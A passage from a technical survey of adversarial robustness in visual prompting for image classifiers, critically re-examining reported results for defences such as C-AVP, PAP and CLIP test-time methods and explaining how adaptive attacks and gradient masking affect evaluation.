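This is a linear layer with 1,000 outputs on top of the encoder. The selector is a classifier whose classes are the clusters, and nobody trained it to resist attacks. An attacker who includes the selector in the loss can look for a perturbation that moves $E(x)$ towards another prototype, or one that fools the classifier even when the right prompt is applied.

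Any rule that picks a prompt based on the attacked image has this problem. To pick the right prompt reliably, it needs features that survive the attack, and a defender with such features could use them to classify the image directly. A universal prompt loses the benefits of matching, but it also prevents the attacker from influencing which prompt is used.

### Patterns computed for each image

Defences from 2025 and 2026 match prompts to images more closely by computing a new pattern for each suspicious one. Most of them protect CLIP, and they usually first check whether an image has been attacked.

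Nie and colleagues blur the incoming image and compare CLIP's features before and after. Fine perturbations lose their effect under blurring, so a large change in the features suggests an attack. If the cosine similarity falls below 0.85, the system takes three gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$, at most 4/255 per pixel, that raises

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

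where $f$ gives the image features and $x_{\text{low}}$ is the blurred image. The first term draws the features towards those of the blurred image, and the second drives them away from where the attack put them. Over 16 datasets, accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 rose from about 1% to 58.1%, and standard accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Blurring alone reached 34.5%.

On some datasets, the defended model classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. On photographs of aircraft types, it classified 31.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 22.7% of clean ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples contain information about the decision boundary that the defence uses. An attacker who knows the true label pushes the features away from it, and a defence that reverses the push recovers some information about the label. When the attack instead steered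 ImageNet images towards chosen wrong classes at 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 46.9%, compared with 60.3% when the attack only pushed away from the correct class. An attacker who took the defence into account would have no reason to reveal the label.

*TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) learns a border for each image, which is closer to the original visual prompt. It detects suspicious images by comparing CLIP's features with and without a fixed border. For each suspicious image, it makes 64 randomly altered copies, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the border in one gradient step to make the predictions even more confident. On eight datasets, with a small CLIP model and 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, the full method reached 39.7% accuracy. A fixed border reached 37.5%, and the learning step raised that to 39.0%. Averaging predictions over altered copies without any border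 gave 34.3%. The learned pattern therefore contributes very little, and most of the gain comes from changing the image in ways the attack was not designed for.

In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues build the gate into the network by editing the weights of one layer so that attacked images produce a large response in a chosen direction. They then correct the flagged images with three gradient steps. Average robust accuracy rose from 1.0% to 52.3% on 16 datasets at 1/255, but the edit means the classifier is no longer strictly frozen. *TAME* (2026) is closer to a bank of prompts. It routes each image among five learned prompts, though these are inside CLIP and are not patterns of pixels.

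Each of these gates relies on a pattern common to familiar attacks, so an attack without that pattern can pass the gate or spoil the correction. Nie and colleagues tested this by altering colours across the whole image instead of adding fine noise. The colour change survives blurring, so the blurred image no longer points towards the right answer. Their defence kept 57.3% accuracy on ImageNet against a small adversarial patch in one corner, but only 3.7% against the colour attack.

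## Do the reported gains survive an attacker who knows the prompts?

Under AutoAttack, phase and amplitude-aware prompting (PAP) raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet18 from 0% to 37.34%, and C-AVP with its own selection rule raised it to 32.26%. In both tests, the attack apparently targeted the network without its prompts, so a defender can rely on these figures only if the prompts stay secret.

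Any single attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Let $S(x')$ be the answer of the complete system, including its prompts and selection rule. An image counts as robust if $S(x')=y$ for every $x'$ within the budget, but a test checks only the image $\hat x$ that the attack returns. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[S(\hat x)=y\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[S(x')=y\ \text{for all}\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

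The difference can be large if the attack was optimising against another system. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the margin of a network with an additive prompt changes by about $\nabla m_y(x+v)^\top\delta$. An attacker who knows the prompt moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of this gradient, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|\nabla m_y(x+v)\|_1$. An attacker who knows only the bare network uses the signs of $\nabla m_y(x)$ instead. Wherever the two signs differ, the perturbation helps the defender. If they agree at a share $a$ of the pixel values, and agreement is unrelated to the size of the gradient, the margin falls by only

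$$(2a-1)\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla m_y(x+v)\|_1 .$$

At 60% agreement, the attack has a fifth of its full strength. A prompt can therefore do well in such a test just by scrambling the gradient's signs, even if the gradient is as large as before and an informed attacker could still exploit it. This cannot happen in a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

### How to attack the whole system

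An evaluator testing a universal prompt only has to include it in the function that AutoAttack attacks, but defences with several prompts need more careful evaluation.

C-AVP's rule compares scores from differently prompted copies of the image, so the attacker should maximise

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x'+v_k)-f_y(x'+v_y).$$

The system misclassifies the image when this is positive. The maximum over classes doesn't block the gradient, because at almost every point a single class scores highest among the wrong ones, and the attacker can follow its gradient. Each step takes one forward pass per class and two backward passes. C-AVP's selection loss contains the same expression, but training evaluates it only on unattacked images. If the system compares probabilities instead of raw scores, the attacker can replace each probability $p$ with $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which preserves their order but doesn't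 level off when the network is confident.

PAP is more awkward to attack because the bare network's prediction determines the prompt. Write $T_j$ for the operation that applies the prompts of class $j$. The attack succeeds exactly when the following quantity is positive:

$$\max_{j}\,\max_{x'}\,\min\Big\{f_j(x')-\max_{k\neq j}f_k(x'),\;\;\max_{k\neq y}f_k(T_jx')-f_y(T_jx')\Big\}.$$

If the first term in the braces is positive, the system selects the prompts of class $j$. If the second is positive, the network gives a wrong answer with those prompts. The attacker can run one search for each $j$, including the true class, and needs only one search to succeed.

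A cheaper attack replaces the choice of prompt with a weighted average of all the prompts. Typical weights are

$$\pi_j(x')=\frac{e^{f_j(x')/t}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x')/t}} .$$

A small temperature $t$ keeps the average close to the real choice but leaves the weights with almost no gradient. Raising $t$ makes the gradient smooth, but it is then the gradient of a system that differs from the real one. A common compromise, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the system's answer with the real rule and uses the smooth replacement only for the gradient. The evaluator has to test the perturbed images on the real system, whichever method produced them.

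### What re-tests of other test-time defences found

The re-test by Croce and colleagues shows how much the target of an attack can matter. All nine defences they tested were less robust than their designers had reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Of the five that used an already adversarially trained network, four made the network less robust and one did not improve it.

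The defence that corrects activations inside a ResNet-20 is the closest parallel to a prompt on an ordinary network. Its designers tested it on images made by attacking the undefended network. When Croce and colleagues repeated that test at 2/255, robust accuracy was 34.5%. It fell to 9.5% when they gave the same 20-step PGD attack an approximate gradient through the defence, and to 5.6% with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. The defence adds its corrections to the activations, so an attacker can treat the corrections as constants in the final pass through the network. The designers had argued that an attack on the full defence was infeasible, partly because the gradients of its optimisation were too hard to compute. A visual prompt is already a constant, so it is even easier to attack.

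Chen and colleagues name a different defence, anti-adversarial perturbation, as the work most closely related to theirs. Alfarra and colleagues (2022) designed it to push each image in the opposite direction from an attack. It changes the image in two gradient steps to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network with 88.0% standard accuracy.

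Making a network more confident in the answer it already gives leaves the answer unchanged but flattens the cross-entropy loss, so an attacker has little gradient to follow. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries, it reduced robust accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial images computed on the undefended network reduced both figures further, to 63.7%. Attacks on the undefended network can therefore be effective, and Croce and colleagues recommend running them alongside attacks on the full defence and counting the worst result.

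They also found that reusing AutoAttack's images can overstate robustness. By default, the software returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails, so on a robust network most of the "attacked" images are clean. One defence's measured robust accuracy was 60.9% when its evaluators transferred these images, and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred high-loss perturbations for every image. On an ordinary ResNet18, where AutoAttack succeeds on every image the network gets right, clean copies make up only about 5% of the test set. But AutoAttack also doesn't increase the network's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one, so a modest change to the image may reverse the misclassification.

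Attacks that use approximate gradients can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) re-tested defences that process an image before classifying it. DISCO kept 47.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but 0% when the attack used the real gradient of the whole defence. DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, fell from 74.38% to 46.84% when gradients from a numerical solver were replaced with gradients computed directly through a shortened version of the process. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on this randomised defence, leaving 63.60% accuracy, because PGD averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise. A prompt defence that survives an attack through a smooth stand-in for its selector therefore still needs further tests.

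### C-AVP and PAP on an ordinary ResNet18

Xu and colleagues published three tests of C-AVP on CIFAR-10, all using a ResNet18 with ordinary training. The results are in per cent. They don't say how they selected prompts for the test in the last row, but they appear to have used the predicted label, as in their main experiments.

| How the system picks a prompt | Attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
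|---|---|---|---|
| C-AVP's own rule | AutoAttack, apparently on the bare network | 52.17 | 32.26 |
| Predicted label | AutoAttack, apparently on the bare network | 92.67 | 0.61 |
| Predicted label, after retraining | 20 or 40 steps, through the prompt | 77.74 | 0.01 |

The first two rows differ because of their selection rules. Under AutoAttack, choosing the prompt by predicted label always gives a wrong prompt, which tends to reinforce the wrong label, much like an anti-adversarial perturbation. C-AVP's own rule also applies the prompt of the true class. The attack was computed without that prompt, so the true class can still get the highest recorded score.

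In the third test, the attacker knows the prompts and solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(\theta,\,T_y(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $T_y$ applies the prompt of the true class. Xu and colleagues first retrained each defence on ten-step versions of this attack, so the prompts had a chance to adapt. C-AVP still classified only one attacked image in 10,000 correctly.

This result doesn't directly refute the 32.26%, because the selection rules differ. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report an attack on the maximum over classes that C-AVP's rule computes. There is good reason to expect such an attack to succeed, however. If an attacked image fools the network under the true class's prompt, some wrong class $k$ satisfies $f_k(x'+v_y)>f_y(x'+v_y)$. Suppose that the prompt for class $k$ raises the score of class $k$ at least as much as the prompt for class $y$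 does. Then

$$f_k(x'+v_k)\;\ge\; f_k(x'+v_y)\;>\;f_y(x'+v_y),$$

and C-AVP's own rule makes the same mistake. Training does not guarantee that condition, but prompts that favour their own class are what the simple version of C-AVP produced and what the trigger loss had to restrain.

PAP did better than C-AVP against the same kind of attack. The table gives the retrained defences' accuracy in per cent. "Frequency prompts" are Huang and colleagues' medium- and high-frequency prompts, which Xu and colleagues adapted to this network.

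| Defence | Standard accuracy | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency prompts | 94.35 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| C-AVP | 77.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PAP | 90.44 | 27.95 | 17.64 |

PAP lost more than ten points when the attack ran for 40 steps instead of 20. The attack had evidently not converged, so 17.64% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the true value may be far lower. If the test used the same step size as training, 2/255, four steps were enough to reach the edge of the budget from the original image, and the attack used the later steps to find a better direction. Needing dozens of steps for this is a common sign of gradient masking.

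Training may have encouraged this, because retraining rewards prompts that keep the loss low after ten steps of the attack. A prompt can keep it low by making perturbations within the budget harmless or by making the harmful ones hard to find in ten steps, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two. A test with more steps, random restarts and a loss that does not depend on confidence would show how much of the remaining 17.64% is real.

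The attack also does not target the selector. It optimises the image to fool the network with the true class's prompts, but at test time the system apparently chooses prompts by the predicted label. If the bare network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, the system applies the prompts that the attacker expected. Otherwise it applies another class's prompts, for which the perturbation was not optimised. An attacker who also steered the prediction, as in the formula for PAP above, could only do better.

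### A blur with no prompt at all

To test whether PAP might work simply by blurring edges, Xu and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to the test images, with and without prompts. The blur averages each pixel with its neighbours and involves no learning. The accuracies below are percentages, again for the ordinary ResNet18.

| Input | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur, no prompt | 94.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
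| Blur only | 70.57 | 25.92 | 56.79 |
| Blur and C-AVP | 65.83 | 25.75 | 53.01 |
| Blur and PAP | 67.83 | 46.57 | 65.38 |
| PAP only | 87.12 | 37.34 | 80.27 |

With only a blur as defence, the ordinary network regains 25.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it becomes less accurate on clean images, as it does with C-AVP's own rule. The 25.92% strongly suggests that Xu and colleagues computed the attacked images on the network alone, since an attack through the blur would be very unlikely to leave an ordinary classifier this accurate. The figure therefore mostly measures how much of an existing perturbation the blur destroys.

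C-AVP's prompts add no robust accuracy beyond the blur's when the predicted label selects them. With its own selection rule and no blur, C-AVP reaches 32.26% robust accuracy, only about six points above the blur alone, and its standard accuracy is 18 points lower. A robust accuracy in the low thirties against adversarial images that were not computed against the prompted classifier is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training gave the prompts any robustness.

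PAP is clearly better than a blur, with higher accuracy both with and without the attack. Combining the two gives the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues conclude that PAP's effect does not come from edge blurring, and the table supports this. But the result would also be expected if the phase filter and the blur each damage perturbations in their own way, so it doesn't show how PAP would do against an attacker who accounts for both.

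Their black-box tests have the same limitation. They computed AutoAttack images on a VGG19 and tested them on the ResNet18, which classified 16.91% correctly without a prompt, 17.27% with C-AVP and 51.90% with PAP. They also ran Square Attack, which could have avoided the masking problem, but gave it only 200 queries. The bare network kept 22.10% accuracy under this attack, although its true robust accuracy is 0%, so PAP's 61.38% is hard to interpret. RayS with 10,000 queries to the complete system would be more informative, because it uses only the final answer and so takes the selection rule into account automatically.

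### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

PAP's most striking figure is its 80.27% accuracy under C&W, the attack of Carlini and Wagner. In simplified form, C&W minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\{m_y(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\},$$

where $m_y$ is the margin of the correct class, $c$ sets the balance between the two terms and $\kappa$ is the confidence that the attacker wants in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues set $\kappa=0$. Once the margin reaches zero, a further step only makes the perturbation larger, so the attack stops right at the decision boundary.

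The linear example with 101 equal weights shows how fragile such a perturbation is. The clean margin was 11, and an attack with the full budget of 0.2 lowered it to −9.2. The smallest successful attack would change each value by just over $11/101\approx0.109$. If any processing of the image shrinks that perturbation by 1%, the margin becomes

$$11-0.99\times 11=0.11,$$

and the classifier is right again. To undo the full-budget attack, the processing would have to shrink the perturbation by about 46%. A prompt that shifts the image slightly can have the same effect as the 1% shrinkage.

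The measurements fit this explanation. Under C&W, the network with a plain blur still correctly classifies 80% of the images it gets right without an attack. C-AVP with its own rule still gets 90% of its own right, with 46.78% robust and 52.17% standard accuracy. Yet it got almost none right against an attacker who knew the prompts. The pattern is weaker under DDN, another attack that searches for small perturbations, where PAP scores 66.22% and the blur alone 40.10%.

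C&W also has no fixed perturbation budget, so an accuracy measured with it is not a robust accuracy at 8/255. If a network resists small perturbations, the attack uses a larger one. Xu and colleagues measured 0.84% accuracy under C&W for an adversarially trained ResNet18 that keeps 44.94% under AutoAttack. On an undefended network, C&W is useful for measuring how large a perturbation the attack needs. When evaluators transfer its images to a prompted system, a positive $\kappa$ makes the test harder. Attacking the prompted system directly avoids the problem.

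### Accuracy that rises under attack

When Huang and colleagues tested C-AVP on the texture dataset DTD, its accuracy rose from 46.0% on clean images to 55.1% under PGD. The attack must have corrected the predictions for at least 9.1% of the test images. An effective attack on the full system could not have done this, because leaving every image unchanged would have kept accuracy at 46.0%.

Two other iterative attacks gave 53.8% and 55.0%, so the result was not peculiar to one PGD run. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 25.4%. If the attack did not include C-AVP's selection rule, this figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Huang and colleagues do not describe a separate attack on that rule. On photographs of bird species, C-AVP scored 43.5% on clean images, 39.1% under PGD and 12.7% under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell in the expected order, but PGD again missed most of the errors that AutoAttack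 found.

The gap between the two attacks is even larger for the frequency prompts of Huang and colleagues, whose accuracy on ImageNet is 69.3% under PGD and 15.9% under AutoAttack. For the adversarially trained wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than two points, because that network's gradients lead towards adversarial examples, while those of the frequency-prompted network mostly do not.

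One suspect is the selector, because the default attack's gradient flows only through the classifier. The differentiable selector that Huang and colleagues tried in its place is a Gumbel-softmax, which mixes the prompts with weights

$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{(s_j+g_j)/t}}{\sum_k e^{(s_k+g_k)/t}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is larger for a closer cluster, and $g_j$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. With this formula, the attacker can compute a gradient through the selector. Accuracy fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues concluded from the remaining accuracy that their method's robustness does not come from obfuscated gradients.

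The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The 15.5-point drop suggests that the hard choice had kept PGD from finding part of the vulnerability. But the selector now has a gradient, so something else must explain the nearly 40 points that still separate PGD from AutoAttack. Adding the scores of the plain and prompted images doesn't explain the gap, because it was just as large when Huang and colleagues left out the plain image.

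Accuracy under C&W rose instead, from 56.8% with the hard choice to 68.6% with the Gumbel-softmax. Giving an attacker more information should not make an attack less successful. The noise probably explains the increase, because it can change the prompt mixture between evaluations, which is enough to disturb an image at the decision boundary. Because of the noise, the attacker should also average gradients over many draws, which Huang and colleagues do not mention doing. Their 14.0% under AutoAttack may therefore also be too high, just as AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

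### What the original C-AVP test attacked

During training, Chen and colleagues computed each attack through the prompt of the image's true class. In describing the test, they denote the "victim model" by the symbol for the frozen network's weights, but they don't make clear whether the attack targeted the network alone or with a prompt in place.

If the attack targeted the bare network, the reported 34.75% measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know the prompts, and it is close to the 32.26% that Xu and colleagues found with the same selection rule and a stronger attack. If the attack targeted the network with the true class's prompt, it was closer to an adaptive attack but still did not account for the competition between the ten prompts. The 34.75% would then be hard to reconcile with the 0.01% in the later test, unless the selection rule accounts for nearly all of the difference.

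The same ambiguity applies to the universal prompt. Its 16.9% robust accuracy measures robustness to an adaptive PGD attack only if the attack included the prompt.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Retraining the network gives much higher robust accuracy. The best AutoAttack result for full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 74.97%, with 95.76% standard accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), obtained it by training a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The top entry on RobustBench scores 73.71%. The second entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard ranks it by its 73.10% under an attack adapted to its added component.

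A fairer comparison is between a prompt and adversarial training on the same architecture. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. On that network, the full AutoAttack suite broke no images that its two PGD-based attacks had missed, which is consistent with an absence of gradient masking. PAP reaches 17.64% on a ResNet18 under a weaker attack, which was still lowering accuracy when it stopped.

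## Does training the prompt help when the frozen model is already robust?

A prompt can use only regions where the frozen network is already stable. Adversarial training creates such regions around many of its training images, so prompting an adversarially trained network is easier.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, tested whether this stability holds when the task changes. They took four networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, a Wide-ResNet-50-2 and a small vision transformer. They froze the weights and learned prompts for eight other datasets, covering flowers, textures, traffic signs, house numbers, satellite images, pet breeds, car models and the everyday classes of CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, they trained the prompts to minimise the ordinary loss on unattacked images, without any objective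 for robustness. The label mapping was one-to-one, and either random or updated during training.

### Reading the reported robustness

Li and colleagues use the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as their attack but do not state its perturbation budget. They attack only the images that the system classifies correctly and report conditional robust accuracy, the share of those images still classified correctly after the attack.

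Take the texture dataset DTD, which has 1,692 test images. With a prompt and the updated mapping, the robust ResNet-50 had 18.38% standard accuracy and 43.09% conditional robust accuracy. It classified 311 images correctly, and 134 of those survived the attack, so its robust accuracy was

$$\frac{311}{1692}\times\frac{134}{311}=\frac{134}{1692}\approx 7.9\%.$$

(The formula printed for standard accuracy counts the images that survive the attack. This must be a misprint, because no whole number of images would then give 43.09%.)

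Some of the results look far better than they are if conditional robust accuracy isn't converted to robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with the random mapping, the ResNet-18 had 75.07% conditional robust accuracy but only 3.53% standard accuracy, so its robust accuracy was 2.7%. When classifying car models with the random mapping, the ResNet-50 got 45 of 8,041 images right, and three of those stayed correct under attack.

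### What the prompts inherit

Li and colleagues first compared one ordinary network with three robust ones on images of flowers, house numbers and textures. Prompts showed no robustness on the ordinary network but a good deal on the robust ones, where the amount varied with the dataset and the network. Networks that did better on ImageNet didn't reliably do better after prompting, so ImageNet scores alone are not enough to choose a source network.

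The prompted robust networks were also less accurate on unattacked images. The table gives results in per cent for ResNet-50 with the updated mapping. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy, ordinary weights | Standard accuracy, robust weights | Conditional robust accuracy, robust weights | Robust accuracy, robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 26.23 | 17.70 | 34.36 | 6.1 |
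| Traffic signs | 53.94 | 17.64 | 74.42 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.87 | 11.51 | 60.80 | 7.0 |

Adversarial training reduces standard accuracy less on ImageNet itself. Zhou and colleagues measured 76.13% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 60.49% for a robust one, a difference of about 16 points, compared with 36 points on the traffic signs. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of prompting a robust network to its more complex decision boundary, which the prompt cannot change, and try to reduce it by merging output classes before the mapping. Another possible reason is that a robust network's scores change slowly as the pixels change, which limits an attacker but may also limit what a prompt can do.

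The patterns learned on the ordinary network resemble random noise, while those learned on the robust networks contain textures and recognisable shapes, including something like a bird in a prompt for the flower dataset and something like a letter Z in another. These textures and shapes appeared with all three robust networks and both mappings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the shapes visible in a trained prompt help explain how it inherits robustness. Training moves the prompt along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels, and in robust networks that gradient tends to follow features people can see. The shapes are therefore evidence about the frozen weights. Any pattern trained through the same gradients would probably acquire similar shapes, so they don't show that the prompt itself makes the system harder to attack.

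### Adversarial training of the prompt

Li and colleagues then trained prompts against attacks on the robust ResNet-50, again with its weights frozen. The table shows the results, in per cent, when output classes are not merged.

| Dataset | Prompt training | Standard accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | Clean images | 17.70 | 34.36 | 6.1 |
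| Flowers102 | Against attacks | 16.16 | 53.27 | 8.6 |
| DTD | Clean images | 18.38 | 43.09 | 7.9 |
| DTD | Against attacks | 17.61 | 51.68 | 9.1 |
| OxfordPets | Clean images | 27.15 | 38.53 | 10.5 |
| OxfordPets | Against attacks | 24.83 | 37.10 | 9.2 |

The 19-point rise on Flowers102 amounts to 2.5 points of robust accuracy, or about 62 more images out of 2,463 classified correctly under attack. The number rises by 20 out of 1,692 on DTD and falls by about 46 out of 3,669 on OxfordPets. Each setting has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs, so the change on DTD could easily be due to chance.

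Part of the gain in conditional robust accuracy on Flowers102 comes from images that the model now classifies correctly under attack. If the adversarially trained prompt had only introduced errors on images that the attack could already break, conditional robust accuracy would have risen from 34.36% to about 37.6% (6.08/16.16), and the actual figure is higher.

Adversarial training took about six times as long and used about 1.5 times the computing resources, which Li and colleagues call intolerable. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), they argued that it would only make the low standard accuracy worse. That seems too harsh for Flowers102, where standard accuracy fell by 1.5 points but robust accuracy rose by 2.5. Six times the training time is also modest for a prompt trained on about 4,000 images. The more serious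 problem is that over 90% of the test images in all three datasets are still misclassified under a one-step attack.

### What a one-step attack can miss

FGSM usually gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than a multi-step attack. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a robust vision transformer with an adversarially trained prompt and a trained output layer. At a budget of 4/255 on Flowers102, the system kept 47.18% accuracy under FGSM, 44.08% under 20 steps of PGD and 40.89% under AutoAttack. On OxfordPets, the figures were 54.36%, 49.33% and 48.42%. Compared with AutoAttack, FGSM overstated robust accuracy by about six points on both datasets, more than twice the largest gain that Li and colleagues found from adversarial training.

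Their comparison could still hold if FGSM overstated the robustness of both prompts equally, but adversarial training can make the overstatement unequal. Training a prompt against a one-step attack may make that attack fail without making the prompt more robust to multi-step attacks. Li and colleagues do not specify which attack they used in training, but the sixfold training time suggests a multi-step one, since a one-step attack would only about double it.

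Research on retraining robust networks suggests this risk may be smaller. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM and PGD for adapting a network in two stages, first the output layer and then all the weights. PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.08 points higher than FGSM's at 4/255 and 1.22 points higher at 8/255, and its training took 4.2 times as long. If the same were true of prompts, most of the extra training time would be unnecessary. Nobody has shown this, and a prompt can adapt far less than a full set of weights.

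### Separating the weights from the prompt

Zhou and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, testing every combination of ordinary or robust weights with prompts trained on clean or attacked images. They attacked each combination with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, computed through the whole system. The table gives standard accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, for prompts laid over the whole image with the updated one-to-one mapping. XCiT-S12 is a vision transformer.

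| Task and network | Ordinary weights, clean prompt | Ordinary weights, adversarial prompt | Robust weights, clean prompt | Robust weights, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 69.22 / 0.00 | 30.25 / 4.45 | 58.01 / 17.77 | 39.91 / 13.78 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | 87.98 / 0.12 | 39.66 / 19.93 | 71.65 / 23.40 | 44.29 / 25.62 |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 57.63 / 0.18 | 4.64 / 2.74 | 38.07 / 11.29 | 33.21 / 11.93 |
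| OxfordPets, XCiT-S12 | 72.01 / 0.00 | 37.33 / 0.17 | 66.87 / 28.61 | 67.37 / 41.02 |
| Traffic signs, XCiT-S12 | 76.03 / 0.00 | 57.33 / 13.13 | 41.80 / 5.15 | 48.34 / 29.58 |

In the first four rows, changing the weights helps more than changing how the prompt is trained. This is clearest on OxfordPets, where robust weights with a clean prompt reach 28.61%, while ordinary weights with an adversarially trained prompt reach 0.17%. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the robust network had already learned stable features for much of this task.

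The weights account for only part of the robustness, though. On the same robust network, adversarially training the prompt adds another 12 points of robust accuracy on OxfordPets without lowering standard accuracy. On traffic signs, which look little like ImageNet photographs, it raises robust accuracy from 5.15% to 29.58%. Conditional robust accuracy rises from 12% to 61%, so most of the gain comes from correct answers becoming harder to overturn. The prompt seems to move the signs into regions where the robust network is stable, which training on clean images doesn't encourage.

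These gains depend heavily on the set-up. With a padding prompt on OxfordPets, adversarial training barely changed the XCiT-S12's robust accuracy, from 30.82% to 30.85%. A second robust transformer also gained much more from the overlay (nine points) than from the padding prompt (less than one). On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell by four points, although it varied by a similar amount between runs. The large gains were measured with 20-step PGD, and Zhou and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for systems that also had a trained output layer.

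Other evidence suggests that robustness comes mainly from the weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. When only the final layer was replaced for a new task, the networks most vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also the most vulnerable on the new task.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the error rates under attack on the source and target tasks, with $R^{\rho}$ a stricter version that also penalises correct answers with a small margin. For a frozen network $f$, input change $I$ and output mapping $O$, they prove that

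$$R_T(O\circ f\circ I)\;\le\; R_S^{\rho}(f)+d(S,T)+R_T^{\rho}(O\circ f^{*}\circ I)+R_S^{\rho}(f^{*}),$$

where $f^{*}$ is the most robust source network of the same type and $d$ measures how differently the networks behave on the two tasks under attack. A more robust source network lowers the first term, which fits the experiments.

However, the bound is too loose to predict them. An ordinary network has 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, so the first term is 1 and the upper bound on the error rate is at least 100%. The robust XCiT-S12 has 39.86% robust accuracy, so its first term is at least 0.60 before the other three are added.

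### The same task, with C-AVP

When the task stays the same, a prompt has no new classes to learn, and its effect on robustness is easier to see. Xu and colleagues added several prompt defences to a ResNet18 that was already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at 8/255. For the last column, they retrained each defence on attacks that included its prompts.

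| Defence on the robust ResNet18 | AutoAttack, apparently on the bare network | 40 steps, through the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.94 | – |
| C-AVP | 45.79 | 45.08 |
| Frequency prompts | 51.50 | 32.22 |
| PAP | 52.31 | 47.04 |
| Gaussian blur, no prompt | 55.51 | – |

C-AVP adds 0.85 points under AutoAttack and leaves standard accuracy at about 84%. On networks trained with TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training, it adds 0.46 and 0.30 points. Even these small gains may come from the prompt disrupting perturbations that were computed for the network without it, since a plain blur raises the same score by more than ten points.

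Under the attack that includes the prompts, C-AVP keeps 45.32% accuracy after 20 steps and 45.08% after 40, so the attack had nearly converged and there is little sign of gradient masking. Practically all of that accuracy comes from the robust network's weights, since C-AVP kept only 0.01% on the ordinary ResNet18 under the same kind of attack. Xu and colleagues do not report the robust network's accuracy without prompts under this attack. It would probably be at least the 44.94% measured under AutoAttack, which is usually stronger, so the results do not demonstrate a gain from C-AVP. PAP's lead of about two points could also come from the difference between the attacks.

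Prompts can make a robust network less robust. The frequency prompts appear to add more than six points of accuracy under an attack that doesn't account for them, but accuracy is only 32.22% under one that does, well below the network's accuracy under AutoAttack with no prompt.

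## How does label mapping affect robustness?

Changing the output mapping can affect robustness as much as changing the prompt. For example, an adversarially trained overlay was much more robust with Zhou and colleagues' trained linear layer than with a one-to-one mapping. The mapping determines which of the frozen classifier's outputs the system compares and how it combines them, so it also determines what an attacker has to change to alter the prediction.

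### From one output per class to all of them

Suppose a frozen network has only four outputs (tabby, lynx, beagle and doormat) and the new task is to tell cats from dogs. Its owner runs 100 training images of each class through the network and counts which output scores highest. These counts are invented:

| Training images | Tabby | Lynx | Beagle | Doormat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 40 | 36 | 4 | 20 |
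| Dogs | 10 | 4 | 56 | 30 |

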